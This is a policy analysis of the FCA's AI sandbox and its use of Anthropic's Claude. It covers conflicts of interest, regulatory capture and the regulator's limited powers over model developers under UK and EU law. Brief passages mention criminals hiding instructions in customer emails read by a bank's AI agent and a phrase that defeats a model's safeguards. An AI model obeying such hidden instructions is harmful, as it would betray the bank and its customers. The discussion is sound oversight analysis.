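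Bias means that a gain changed someone's judgement. It is much harder to prove than a conflict of interest, because nobody can see what the same people would have decided without the gain. There is no published evidence that the FCA has favoured Anthropic, or that participants have exaggerated what Claude did for them. But the FCA, Anthropic and the participants all have interests that a careful outsider would want to know about, and so do Amazon and NVIDIA, which have roles in the programme and own part of Anthropic.

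### What the FCA gains

If Anthropic supplies Claude free, which the FCA has not confirmed, the programme receives a benefit in kind, though its value may be modest. If five people at each of the 21 organisations used a plan that normally costs £150 per person a month, the total over five and a half months would be about £87,000, less than a third of the price of Advai's tendered contract. Heavy use of Claude Code or the API could cost several times as much, but the FCA could probably afford it for a programme of this size.

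The relationship with Anthropic may matter more to the FCA than the money. The regulator has a duty to support growth, and a well-known developer makes its programme more attractive to firms and ministers. Officials who want Anthropic's help with a third cohort have a reason to avoid actions that would embarrass the company, such as publishing how often Claude failed in participants' tests.

The FCA may also have to take decisions that affect Anthropic. The Treasury can designate a supplier to UK finance as a critical third party, which lets the financial regulators directly oversee its most important services. The Treasury consults those regulators first, so the FCA could have to advise on whether to designate its own supplier.

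Parliament's Treasury Committee had asked about these relationships before the supply of Claude began. In September 2025 its chair wrote to six AI providers, including Amazon and Anthropic, to ask about their contacts with the FCA and the Bank of England and how they would respond to designation, according to Vixio's *Treasury Committee Questions For Big Tech Unlikely To Herald New Rules* (2025). In its reply, Anthropic highlighted Claude for Financial Services, which connects financial institutions to their data providers. According to Radmore's *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee*, the biggest providers expected designation and supported the regime, but warned against duplicating existing oversight. Some smaller providers, and some that did not see finance as their focus, did not expect to be designated. Radmore does not say which group Anthropic was in.

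The Committee then called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, and said it was unclear why the Treasury had been so slow, according to JD Supra's *UK Treasury Committee Report Expresses Concern Over Current Approach To AI*. The Treasury answered that it was gathering evidence and expected designations in 2026, as Financial Institutions News (2026) reported in April. These complaints came before July 2026, so the supply of Claude cannot have caused the delay, but it gives people a new reason to ask about any further delay that involves Anthropic.

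### What Anthropic gains

Sales to the participants would add very little to Anthropic's revenue. If all 21 organisations became customers and each spent $100,000 a year, the total would be $2.1 million. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s $10bn bet on Anthropic IPO, and chip guarantees behind AI borrowings* reports that Anthropic's sales were running at an annual rate of $81 billion in October, so the participants would add less than 0.003%.

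Access to the wider financial sector is valuable to a model supplier. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst argues that Anthropic has to become so embedded in its business customers' operations that leaving becomes costly. The analyst says the next test in finance and health care is whether Anthropic can turn existing relationships into large, repeatable sales. A programme in which banks, insurers and their software suppliers learn to use Claude with the regulator's support helps Anthropic pursue both goals.

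Anthropic's listing documents describe a similar pattern among individual users, who try Claude, recommend it at work and "seed adoption" across the organisation, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. A sandbox is a different setting, and Anthropic has not said that it supplies the FCA for this reason. But a developer at Scottish Widows who spends five months with Claude Code could similarly encourage its adoption at a much larger employer.

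Anthropic also learns what financial firms want from a model and where it falls short. It can also mention the FCA to cautious customers or to regulators abroad, because the FCA's disclaimer of endorsement covers only participants' products.

Anthropic's motives may not be purely commercial. It is a public benefit corporation, a type of American company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can generally elect most of the board. Helping a regulator understand AI would fit Anthropic's purpose but would also help sales, and the FCA has to manage the conflict whichever motive is stronger.

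Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, six days before the cohort's showcase. The listing will make the company more sensitive to what regulators publish. If the FCA reported that Claude had missed a third of test frauds, for example, Anthropic would now have to worry about its share price as well as the embarrassment.

### Amazon's and NVIDIA's stakes in Anthropic

Amazon Web Services provided cloud computing for the sandbox's first cohort, according to NayaOne, and Amazon is the partner of Ubyx, a participant in the second. NVIDIA has supported both cohorts. The figures below for Amazon's stake in Anthropic come from the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

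| Company | Stake in Anthropic at the listing | Other business with Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6%, worth about $161 billion | Rents it computers; sells Claude to cloud customers and keeps a fee |
| NVIDIA | About 0.7% bought at the listing for roughly $10 billion, plus any earlier holding | Its systems run Claude on Microsoft's cloud |
| NayaOne | None known | None known |

Amazon also holds convertible notes, which are loans it can exchange for Anthropic shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%, but it can convert them only while it owns no more than 12% of Anthropic, so its present stake prevents further conversion.

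NVIDIA's total holding in Anthropic is not public. It announced an investment and a technology partnership before the listing, but Anthropic had to name shareholders with less than 5% only if they were selling in the offering, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. NVIDIA therefore presumably owns less than 5%.

Neither company can direct Anthropic through its shares. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and it has no seat or observer on the board, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*. Amazon's influence comes from its other business with Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Cloud marketplaces, mainly those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

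Amazon's interest in Ubyx's choice of model is less obvious than its stake in Anthropic suggests. If Ubyx built its product on Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon would earn a fee on the model and benefit as a shareholder from Anthropic's growth. If Ubyx chose Nova, Amazon's own family of models, Amazon would earn money from that instead. The FCA has not said what the partnership involves. NVIDIA's position is similar to Amazon's. It sells chips to companies that run Claude, but it also publishes Nemotron, a family of open models that participants could run on its hardware.

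Investors do not always protect the companies they invest in. Amazon found the weakness behind the June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5, and the finding came out despite Amazon's large stake in Anthropic, the model's developer.

The ties still matter when the FCA wants a second opinion. If it asked NVIDIA or Amazon whether a fraud detector needed Claude or would work as well with a small open model, it would be asking a shareholder in Anthropic. NVIDIA's wider investment strategy raises the same problem. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that NVIDIA spent $58.1 billion on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October, and that critics ask whether it is funding demand for its own chips.

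Anthropic acknowledges such conflicts in its own business. Its prospectus, as Lichtenberg reports, describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and adds that they may learn things about Anthropic's operations that help them compete. A start-up in the sandbox could face a similar conflict with Anthropic, which supplies its model and also sells its own product for financial firms.

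### Why participants might praise the tools

A participant disappointed with Claude would have little to gain by saying so at the showcase. It may want a place in AI Live Testing, help from the FCA with authorisation, or cheaper access to Claude next year. Anthropic also asks customers, in its standard terms, to consider joint marketing requests in good faith.

Entry to a sandbox may also help a firm raise money, which gives it another reason to present its test as a success. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied the FCA's original sandbox for financial technology in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper. Firms that entered raised 15% more capital afterwards, relative to firms that did not enter. Their probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. If that is a relative increase, a firm with a 10% chance of raising money would have a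 15% chance after entry.

A simple comparison of this kind is weak because the FCA chooses promising firms, which investors might have backed anyway. The researchers therefore compared firms in early cohorts with firms in later ones, which had also passed the FCA's selection, rather than with firms that never entered. The effect on funding was similar. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), also found that entry improved firms' survival and increased their patenting.

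The staggered design does not rule out that stronger firms applied earlier, or that firms applied just when they were preparing to look for investors. The study measured benefits to firms, so it cannot show whether their customers did better.

The result may not carry over to the Supercharged Sandbox either. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* attributes the extra funding to investors knowing more about the firms, and to the firms having lower regulatory costs or less uncertainty about the rules. The original sandbox let firms test products on real customers, often with a limited authorisation, which could help in both ways. The Supercharged Sandbox offers no authorisation and no real customers. Investors may still take admission as a sign of quality, but the effect is probably smaller.

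### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation in 1971. A few companies with a lot to gain from a rule will organise and lobby for it, while millions of people who each lose a little will not. Politicians and officials then hear mostly from the companies, which can also offer votes, money or jobs.

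In 2014 the legal scholar James Kwak described cultural capture, a subtler form of regulatory capture in which regulators adopt an industry's views because they identify with its people, respect their status or meet them often. It can happen without anyone offering anything improper. Kwak's account fits the FCA's arrangement better than Stigler's. If FCA staff learn what a strong model can do mainly by watching firms use Claude, they may come to treat Claude's limits as the limits of AI and Anthropic's view of the risks as neutral.

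Signs of regulatory capture could include the FCA softening its advice on dependence, arguing against designating Anthropic, or publishing successes and omitting failures. The evidence so far on the first is against capture, because the FCA's October 2026 advice to keep fallback options does not favour Anthropic. The other two cannot yet be judged, because the FCA's position on designating Anthropic is not public and it has published no results from the second cohort.

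The funding study measured what happened to firms that entered a sandbox, but not to the regulator or the companies that supplied it, so it doesn't help assess these conflicts of interest.

### The rules on gifts, procurement and staff interests

The FCA's code of conduct for staff covers their personal investments, outside interests, gifts and hospitality. These rules matter more since Anthropic's listing in November, because any FCA employee can now buy its shares. The FCA could require staff who work on the sandbox to declare holdings in Anthropic, Amazon and NVIDIA, if the code does not already require this.

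The Procurement Act 2023 requires public bodies to identify and manage conflicts of interest in the purchases it covers, and the FCA assessed possible conflicts when it hired Advai. But the Act applies to contracts "for pecuniary interest", which broadly means that the supplier gets something of economic value in return, so it probably would not cover free access to Claude.

A gift to the programme is not a gift to an employee and is probably not a purchase, so it may fall outside the rules for both.

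The FCA is stricter with some of the firms it regulates. A firm that gives independent investment advice may accept only minor benefits in kind from third parties, and must disclose them. The benefits must be capable of improving the service to the client and too small to impair the firm's duty to act in the client's best interests. If a fund manager gave such an adviser free software for five months, the adviser would have to check whether the software met those tests.

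The rule does not bind the FCA, but its tests are sensible to apply. Claude probably improves the programme, so it would pass the first. Whether the benefit is small depends on its price and on how much the FCA would mind losing it. On disclosure, the FCA announced the supply and named the supplier but has not published the value or terms.

### Replies to the concern

Firms do not have to use Claude. They can bring their own models, as Napier AI did in the first cohort. This is a fair answer to the worry that the FCA forces firms to become Anthropic's customers, but the FCA's own conflict would be the same even if only three firms used Claude.

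The FCA chooses the participants, and nothing suggests that Anthropic had a say. But the choice of supplier matters more for conflicts of interest, and the FCA has not explained how it made that choice.

A regulator learns little about AI by keeping its distance from the people who build and use it. The MHRA learned how hard it is to replace one version of Claude with another because NHS England tried it in the AI Airlock. A financial regulator that had never watched a firm work with a strong model would write worse guidance. This justifies close contact with developers and may justify accepting free tools, but it does not justify relying on only one developer or keeping the terms private. Hong Kong's regulators also learned a good deal about language models, with each bank choosing its own.

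### Remedies

*Published agreements* would cost the least. The FCA could state what Anthropic supplies, what it would have cost, who made the first approach and what the FCA promised in return, leaving out security details. Utah published its whole agreement with Doctronic, which includes a publicity clause. A similar clause would limit what Anthropic gains from the FCA's name. Publication would not remove the conflict, but it would let others judge how serious it is.

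The Treasury Committee could also get some of this information by asking for it. In the Committee's letter to Anthropic, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, Hillier (2025) told the company that she would publish its answers. Jessica Rusu, who announced the supply on the FCA's behalf, appeared before the Treasury Committee (2025) that October.

In an *open call*, the FCA would invite any developer to supply a model on the same published conditions. This would answer the question of why it chose Anthropic, and might take a few weeks of staff time. Large developers would have an advantage because they can most easily afford to give their products away, so an open call would work better if the FCA also accepted open-weight models that NayaOne could host.

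Using several suppliers would leave the FCA less attached to any one of them and let participants compare models. But the suppliers of Claude, Gemini and GPT models would still be financially connected, because Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic and NVIDIA has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. The FCA should ask each supplier to declare its stakes in the others.

*Paid access* removes the gift. If the FCA bought Claude for the whole cohort, procurement law would probably apply, including its duty to check for conflicts. But the FCA would then be spending public money to introduce firms to one developer. Vouchers would avoid this. In the example above, £87,000 divided among 21 organisations is a little over £4,000 each, which participants could spend on whichever model they wanted. But the FCA would have to check invoices from several developers, and some participants would need help choosing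 a model.

None of these steps covers the FCA's advice to the Treasury on designation. To address that, the FCA could keep staff who run the sandbox, and who depend on Anthropic's cooperation, out of decisions about supervising the company. Those staff could still pass on what they have learned about Claude in writing, so that their colleagues know where the information came from.

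## What the regulator can see and compel

The FCA can demand information from a bank that takes part in its test programmes, and can restrict or fine the bank if it breaks the rules. It has no such general power over the company that trained the bank's model. Anthropic is accountable by contract to its customers, which the FCA regulates, so the FCA learns about the model mostly from the firms that use it.

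### The perimeter and the firm's responsibility

The regulatory perimeter is the legal boundary between the firms and activities a regulator may supervise and those it may not. In UK finance, a company needs authorisation under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 to accept deposits, give investment advice or carry on certain other activities as a business. Training a general-purpose model and selling access to it is not one of these activities, even if every customer is a bank. A developer might come within the perimeter if its assistant recommended particular investments to consumers, but supplying Claude to the sandbox does not bring Anthropic within it.

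Some participants are probably outside the FCA's regulatory perimeter too. For example, calQrisk sells compliance software, which does not normally require authorisation. The FCA can remove such a company from the programme, but cannot supervise it as it supervises Scottish Widows.

An authorised firm stays responsible for work it passes to a supplier. If a firm relies on a supplier for an important function, the FCA's outsourcing rules generally require it to ensure that the firm, its auditors and the regulator can access the relevant data and premises. The operational resilience rules require banks, insurers, payments companies and some others to identify their most important services, decide how much disruption would be tolerable, and know which suppliers each service depends on. Under the senior managers regime, which covers most authorised firms, the FCA can act against a senior manager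 who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a rule breach in the area they run.

It is not always clear whether buying access to a model counts as outsourcing an important function. The outsourcing rules exclude standardised services such as price feeds, and a firm could argue that API access to Claude is equally standard. That argument is reasonable for a coding tool but poor for a fraud assistant whose recommendations affect whether customers can move their money. If the rules apply, Anthropic's standard terms may not satisfy them, because the audit right covers only data protection and security. In that case, the firm would have to negotiate a broader one.

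These rules have little effect until a firm enters live testing or launches its product. In the Supercharged Sandbox, a prototype handling synthetic payments performs no function for a real customer, so the FCA's access to information depends mainly on the programme's conditions.

The 2000 Act also gives regulators two ways to reach a supplier directly. The FCA can order a review of an authorised firm by an independent expert, known as a skilled person. Anyone who supplies the firm with services connected to the matter under review must give the expert reasonable help, and the FCA can ask a court to enforce this. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, can demand information relevant to financial stability from companies that provide services to authorised firms.

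Parliament did not write either power with AI developers in mind. A skilled person's review starts with a concern about one firm, and the PRA's power is for threats to the financial system, so neither suits routine checks on a model. Enforcing them against Anthropic's Irish company or its American parent could also be slow.

### What firms cannot learn from model providers

The FCA can get from a firm only what the firm knows or can obtain. Its 2025 consultation on live testing drew many complaints about how little that is. According to the FCA, respondents asked how a buyer can know whether a model will behave as expected, what would persuade providers to be more open, and how much transparency the rules require.

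The buyer also carries the regulatory risk. Some respondents pointed out that the FCA could fault a firm for not testing a bought model enough, even though the supplier had withheld the information that would have guided the tests.

Firms may not know which models they depend on. Suppliers increasingly build AI into other products, and respondents said firms were falling behind in checking where that AI came from and what controls it had. A bank might buy software for handling complaints without learning that it sends each complaint to an outside developer's model. If the FCA then asked the bank for a list of its model providers, the bank could give an incomplete one in good faith.

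A few respondents wanted live testing to settle what a firm should do when a vendor cannot or will not explain its product. An answer would be valuable, and one possibility is that the firm should use the product only for tasks where it can check every output. Employees using the fraud assistant can do this if they have enough time and can see the payment records.

The FCA's summary gives respondents' opinions without stating how many held each one or what the FCA itself thinks. But NHS England's experience of comparing two versions of Claude supports those opinions.

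### What a supervisor might ask for

The FCA's main tool with an authorised firm is a written notice under section 165 of the 2000 Act, which requires the firm to hand over information or documents the FCA reasonably needs for its work. The FCA has similar powers over payments companies under separate regulations. Firms must also tell the FCA, unprompted, about anything it would reasonably expect to know. The table compares this with what the FCA can get from a model provider, and with what it could get if the Treasury designated that provider as a critical third party.

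| Information | From an authorised participant | From an undesignated provider | From a designated provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version history | Yes, for the versions the firm used | Only what it publishes or has promised its customers | Probably, if it bears on resilience |
| Test results | Yes, including failed tests | No general power over its internal tests | Resilience tests, but probably not tests of the quality of answers |
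| Incident reports | Yes, including incidents that a supplier caused | No duty to report to the FCA | Yes, for serious incidents affecting critical services |
| Logs of requests and replies | Yes, if the firm kept them | Through the participant, as far as its contract allows | Possibly, if needed to investigate an incident |
| Weights | Only if the firm runs its own copy | No | Legally doubtful, and of little use for checking resilience |

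The participant's records are therefore the FCA's best evidence, and their value depends on what the firm chose to keep. If the payments company logged only the assistant's recommendations, the FCA could not later work out which version of Claude produced them. A provider that deletes requests after 30 days cannot supply the missing information a year later.

The model's weights would be of limited use to the FCA, which would need expensive computers to run the model and could not find its faults by inspecting the weights. The FCA could repeat a test without them if the provider kept the tested version available over the API. No financial rule obliges Anthropic to do that, but it could agree to.

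A firm in a test programme may also show the FCA more than the law requires, because it wants advice. Respondents to the consultation asked the FCA to keep live testing separate from its ordinary supervision. Firms will be more open if a failed test does not lead to an investigation, but strict separation could leave a bank's supervisors unaware of a weakness their colleagues had already seen. A sensible compromise would be to keep early failures within the programme and tell supervisors about anything that could harm customers outside the test.

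From 18 March 2027, firms will report operational incidents and their use of third parties to the FCA, the PRA and the Bank of England under a new regime, according to a briefing by the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). The regulators should be able to see from these reports how many firms rely on the same developer, which no single firm can tell them.

### Critical third parties

Parliament added the critical third party regime to the 2000 Act in 2023. Under section 312L, the Treasury may designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury considers how important the services are to essential activities, and how many and what kinds of firms use them. It must also give the supplier a chance to respond.

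The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) explains that the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee only the resilience of a designated supplier's critical services. Designation does not make the supplier an authorised firm. The supplier must identify and manage risks to those services and keep regulators and customers informed, particularly during major incidents. The regulators' rules also require it to test how it would cope with severe disruption, assess its own compliance every year and manage risks from its own suppliers. It may not suggest that the regulators have endorsed it. The same restriction would have been useful for the suppliers to the FCA's sandbox.

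The regulators can demand information, investigate and give directions. If a supplier breaks the rules, they can criticise it publicly, set conditions on its services to financial firms or stop it from providing them. They cannot fine it. Stopping the service would hurt the banks that depend on it sooner than it would hurt the supplier, so public criticism and conditions are the more credible threats.

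#### Nine designations and no independent AI developer

The Treasury's first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, the day the sandbox's second cohort began:

- Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL
- Google Cloud EMEA Limited
- Microsoft Ireland Operations Ltd
- Oracle Corporation UK Limited

In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, which supply services such as investment software and payments, according to The Paypers. Neither list includes Anthropic or OpenAI.

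The regime may still cover some use of their models. A bank can use Claude through Amazon's cloud, and Google sells its Gemini models through its own. But the regulators oversee only the services they consider systemic, and they have not published whether these include access to AI models. If those services do include it, Amazon would have to manage the risk that Anthropic withdraws a version or goes offline. A bank that bought Claude directly from Anthropic would not have that protection.

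Even full coverage would leave a gap, because a change in a model's recommendations may not count as a resilience problem, as an outage would. If an updated model began to recommend holding more payments by older customers, the service would still be running normally, and the supplier would probably have no incident to report. The firm would have to find the problem through its own monitoring.

The case for designating Anthropic under the present test is not strong. Few UK financial firms seem to run essential services on Claude in a way that could threaten the whole financial system if Claude failed. That could change within a few years, and the Treasury could then designate Anthropic without new legislation. According to HSF Kramer, the Treasury expects more designations but intends to keep the total small.

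### The Treasury Committee's criticism

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's inquiry into AI in finance lasted almost a year and received 84 written submissions, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Committee's report of 20 January 2026 accused the regulators of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public and the financial system to serious harm. The Committee called for designations by the end of the year and asked the FCA for practical guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who is accountable when it causes harm, according to SCL's *Treasury Committee says AI in financial services risk harms*.

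In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability agreed that the effects of AI would be broad and lasting, but denied that the Bank was waiting to see what happened. Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* reports that the Bank planned to test whether AI agents in financial markets would copy one another's trades. The FCA said that AI changes too quickly for traditional rules and guidance to be the right response, but it agreed to publish examples of good practice and did so in October.

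The regulators had done more than wait. They had surveyed firms, run test programmes and studied the risks. But the Committee was right that the strongest legal power over suppliers was unused. The regime had been in force since January 2025, and the first designation came 18 months later.

The Treasury then met the Committee's deadline for cloud companies but not for independent AI developers. The Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, did not press the point. HSF Kramer quotes her as saying that "there may come a time" when the government should consider designating specific AI firms.

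The Mills Review, an independent review commissioned by the FCA, made a similar argument shortly before the first designations. According to HSF Kramer's summary, it expects much critical financial infrastructure to run on AI by 2030 and asks the FCA's board to consider coordinating the operational resilience and critical third party regimes more closely. Closer coordination would help regulators notice when several firms' resilience plans name the same developer as the fallback.

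### The EU's powers over developers and technology suppliers

The EU's AI Act regulates model developers directly. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the model's training content, and give companies that build on the model the information they need to understand what it can and cannot do. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect them against cyber attack and report serious incidents. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents* describes these additional duties, in Article 55, as continuous work rather than a single emergency power.

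Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model through an API or by other technical means, and order a provider to reduce a risk or take a model off the EU market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The FCA has none of these powers and no right to see what the Commission learns, though the Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators under a suitable agreement. British firms may benefit even without such an agreement, because a developer that has written documentation for customers in France can easily give it to customers in Britain. The documentation describes the model in general, however, so a payments company would still have to find out for itself how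 often the model misses British fraud.

The EU's counterpart to the critical third party regime is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. Under DORA, the EU's financial supervisors designate and oversee critical technology suppliers. They can inspect a supplier, make recommendations and, if it refuses to cooperate, impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months.

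The first list under DORA, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the European businesses of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. The EU's financial supervisors therefore reached much the same result as the Treasury, but they have less need to designate AI developers because the Commission already has powers over the developers' models. HSF Kramer notes that the UK and EU authorities have agreed to share information about the suppliers they oversee.

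### The AI Security Institute's voluntary access

The AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical specialists, does the UK government's closest equivalent to the Commission's testing. It tests leading models for dangerous abilities, often before release, but it needs the developers' agreement because it has no power to demand a model.

That weakness became visible in September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the Institute early access, the first time it had left the Institute out of pre-release tests. The Institute's director told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model when it came out. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which relays Politico's reporting, the White House had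 asked both companies to hold these models back until American officials had tested them.

An American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. But the Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the policy may concern who tests first rather than whether the British test at all. A delay still matters, because a British company could buy Opus 5.5 as soon as it went on sale, before the government's experts had examined it. Participants in the FCA's sandbox may have been among the early users, if the programme offered that model.

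The AI minister said in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), that by 12 October the Institute was again testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The government had spent the previous weeks negotiating with the developers and the United States. Narayan did not name any model from Anthropic or OpenAI, so it is unclear whether the Institute had received their models that were withheld in September.

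The Institute's tests would give a financial supervisor limited help even with full access. The Institute concentrates on dangers such as cyber attacks and loss of human control, while the FCA needs to know whether a model treats borrowers fairly or can recognise a scam. Their interests overlap in security. A bank whose AI agent reads customers' emails needs to know how easily a criminal could hide instructions in them, and the Institute has the skills to test that across all the leading models.

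### The clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the UK's 2018 rules on cyber security for essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. It would bring data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT into those rules and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Twelve regulators enforce the rules in their sectors, according to the government's *Summary of the Bill*. The FCA is not one of them, because banks have their own regime.

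In October, Narayan promised to consider strengthening the bill against AI risks. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that he had announced no new power and no duty on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment intended to help it understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

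Commentators disagree about how far the clause goes. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refuse. In Miller's *Cyber security*, the head of a company that monitors AI agents describes a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. Miller adds that a minister could not immediately give MPs an example of what it would cover.

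Both accounts can be partly right if the clause lets ministers write broad investigation powers that they can use only after certain incidents. Miller's account fits the government's stated purpose better. Much will depend on the regulations, so it is too early to treat the clause as a general power to test models.

Smith also points to a different part of the bill, under which regulators could designate a "critical supplier" to an essential service. Smith argues that this might include the developer of a model that an energy company or data centre uses. The supplier would have to be important enough for disruption to affect the economy or the daily life of the country, according to Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. The government's examples are companies that provide diagnostics to the NHS or chemicals to water companies. A developer whose model helps to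 run the grid might qualify, but one whose model only drafts an energy company's emails would be unlikely to.

The Lords added the AI clause, and MPs debated the bill in late November. In early December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described it as "upcoming", so the bill does not seem to have become law. TechRadar reported that the government rejected a separate proposal for a "kill switch", arguing that Britain could not turn AI off by blocking it at home.

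The FCA would benefit indirectly. If a data centre that hosts a model also serves banks, an investigation under the bill might uncover a weakness that matters to finance. The FCA would depend on another part of government to pass on the finding.

### Testing the system or overseeing the model

The FCA tests AI systems in use rather than the models behind them, which leaves the checking to firms that must answer for the results. This approach also suits the FCA, which knows far more about lending and payments than about training neural networks. If it tried to certify Claude, firms might treat the certificate as a substitute for testing their own products.

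The weakness of this approach is that each firm sees only its own results. Suppose 40 payments companies use the same model, and at each one it wrongly holds one payment a day, usually to someone who has recently changed their name. Each company may tolerate this, but across the sector it adds up to 40 mistakes a day, or 14,600 a year, mostly affecting the same small group of people.

The FCA could find this pattern by comparing the companies' records, without any power over the developer. Pooling the records would also make rare errors much easier to detect. If 20 companies each ran 300 cases without an error of a certain kind, one company's results could rule out an error rate above about 1%, while the combined 6,000 cases could rule out a rate above about 0.05%. This works only if the companies test the same model version on similar tasks and mark errors in the same way. The FCA could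 ask for that in its programmes, where it already chooses the firms and reads their reports.

Pooled records would not show the FCA a problem before it reached firms. A developer may learn from one customer that a certain phrase defeats its model's safeguards, and the same phrase would work against every bank that uses the model. No financial rule requires an undesignated developer to warn the FCA. The FCA might learn of the weakness from the news, as firms did when the United States restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This gap in reporting is the best argument for direct oversight, and it supports a duty to report serious faults more clearly than it supports official approval of models.

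The objection to compulsory duties is that developers might keep their best models out of the UK. In December 2026 the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said that the country could lose access to frontier models if the law forced independent testing, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Smith makes a similar argument and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

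Those figures suggest that stricter AI law has a real but modest drawback. The EU's AI law is much stricter than the UK's, yet the difference is four percentage points, and other EU laws may explain some of it. The UK's lighter approach also did not protect the AI Security Institute's access in September. A duty to report faults should worry developers less than a duty to submit models for testing before release, because they already have to report serious incidents in the EU.

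The FCA could get some of this information from its own supplier without waiting for Parliament. As a condition of joining its programme, it could require the developer to provide a dated list of model versions, give notice before retiring one, warn of faults that affect financial products, and keep the tested version available for a year after the showcase. These terms would be a small burden on Anthropic, and the company has good commercial reasons to accept them. The FCA may already have agreed something similar, but it has not published the terms.

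Such an agreement would cover only the sandbox, so it would not help the FCA with a large bank that runs a live service on an OpenAI model. The reports that firms start filing in March 2027 will be a better guide to whether the Treasury should designate a developer. If they show that several large banks could not process payments without the same company's model, the case for designation would be strong, though the regulators would still need the banks' own records to judge how well customers fare when banks use the model.
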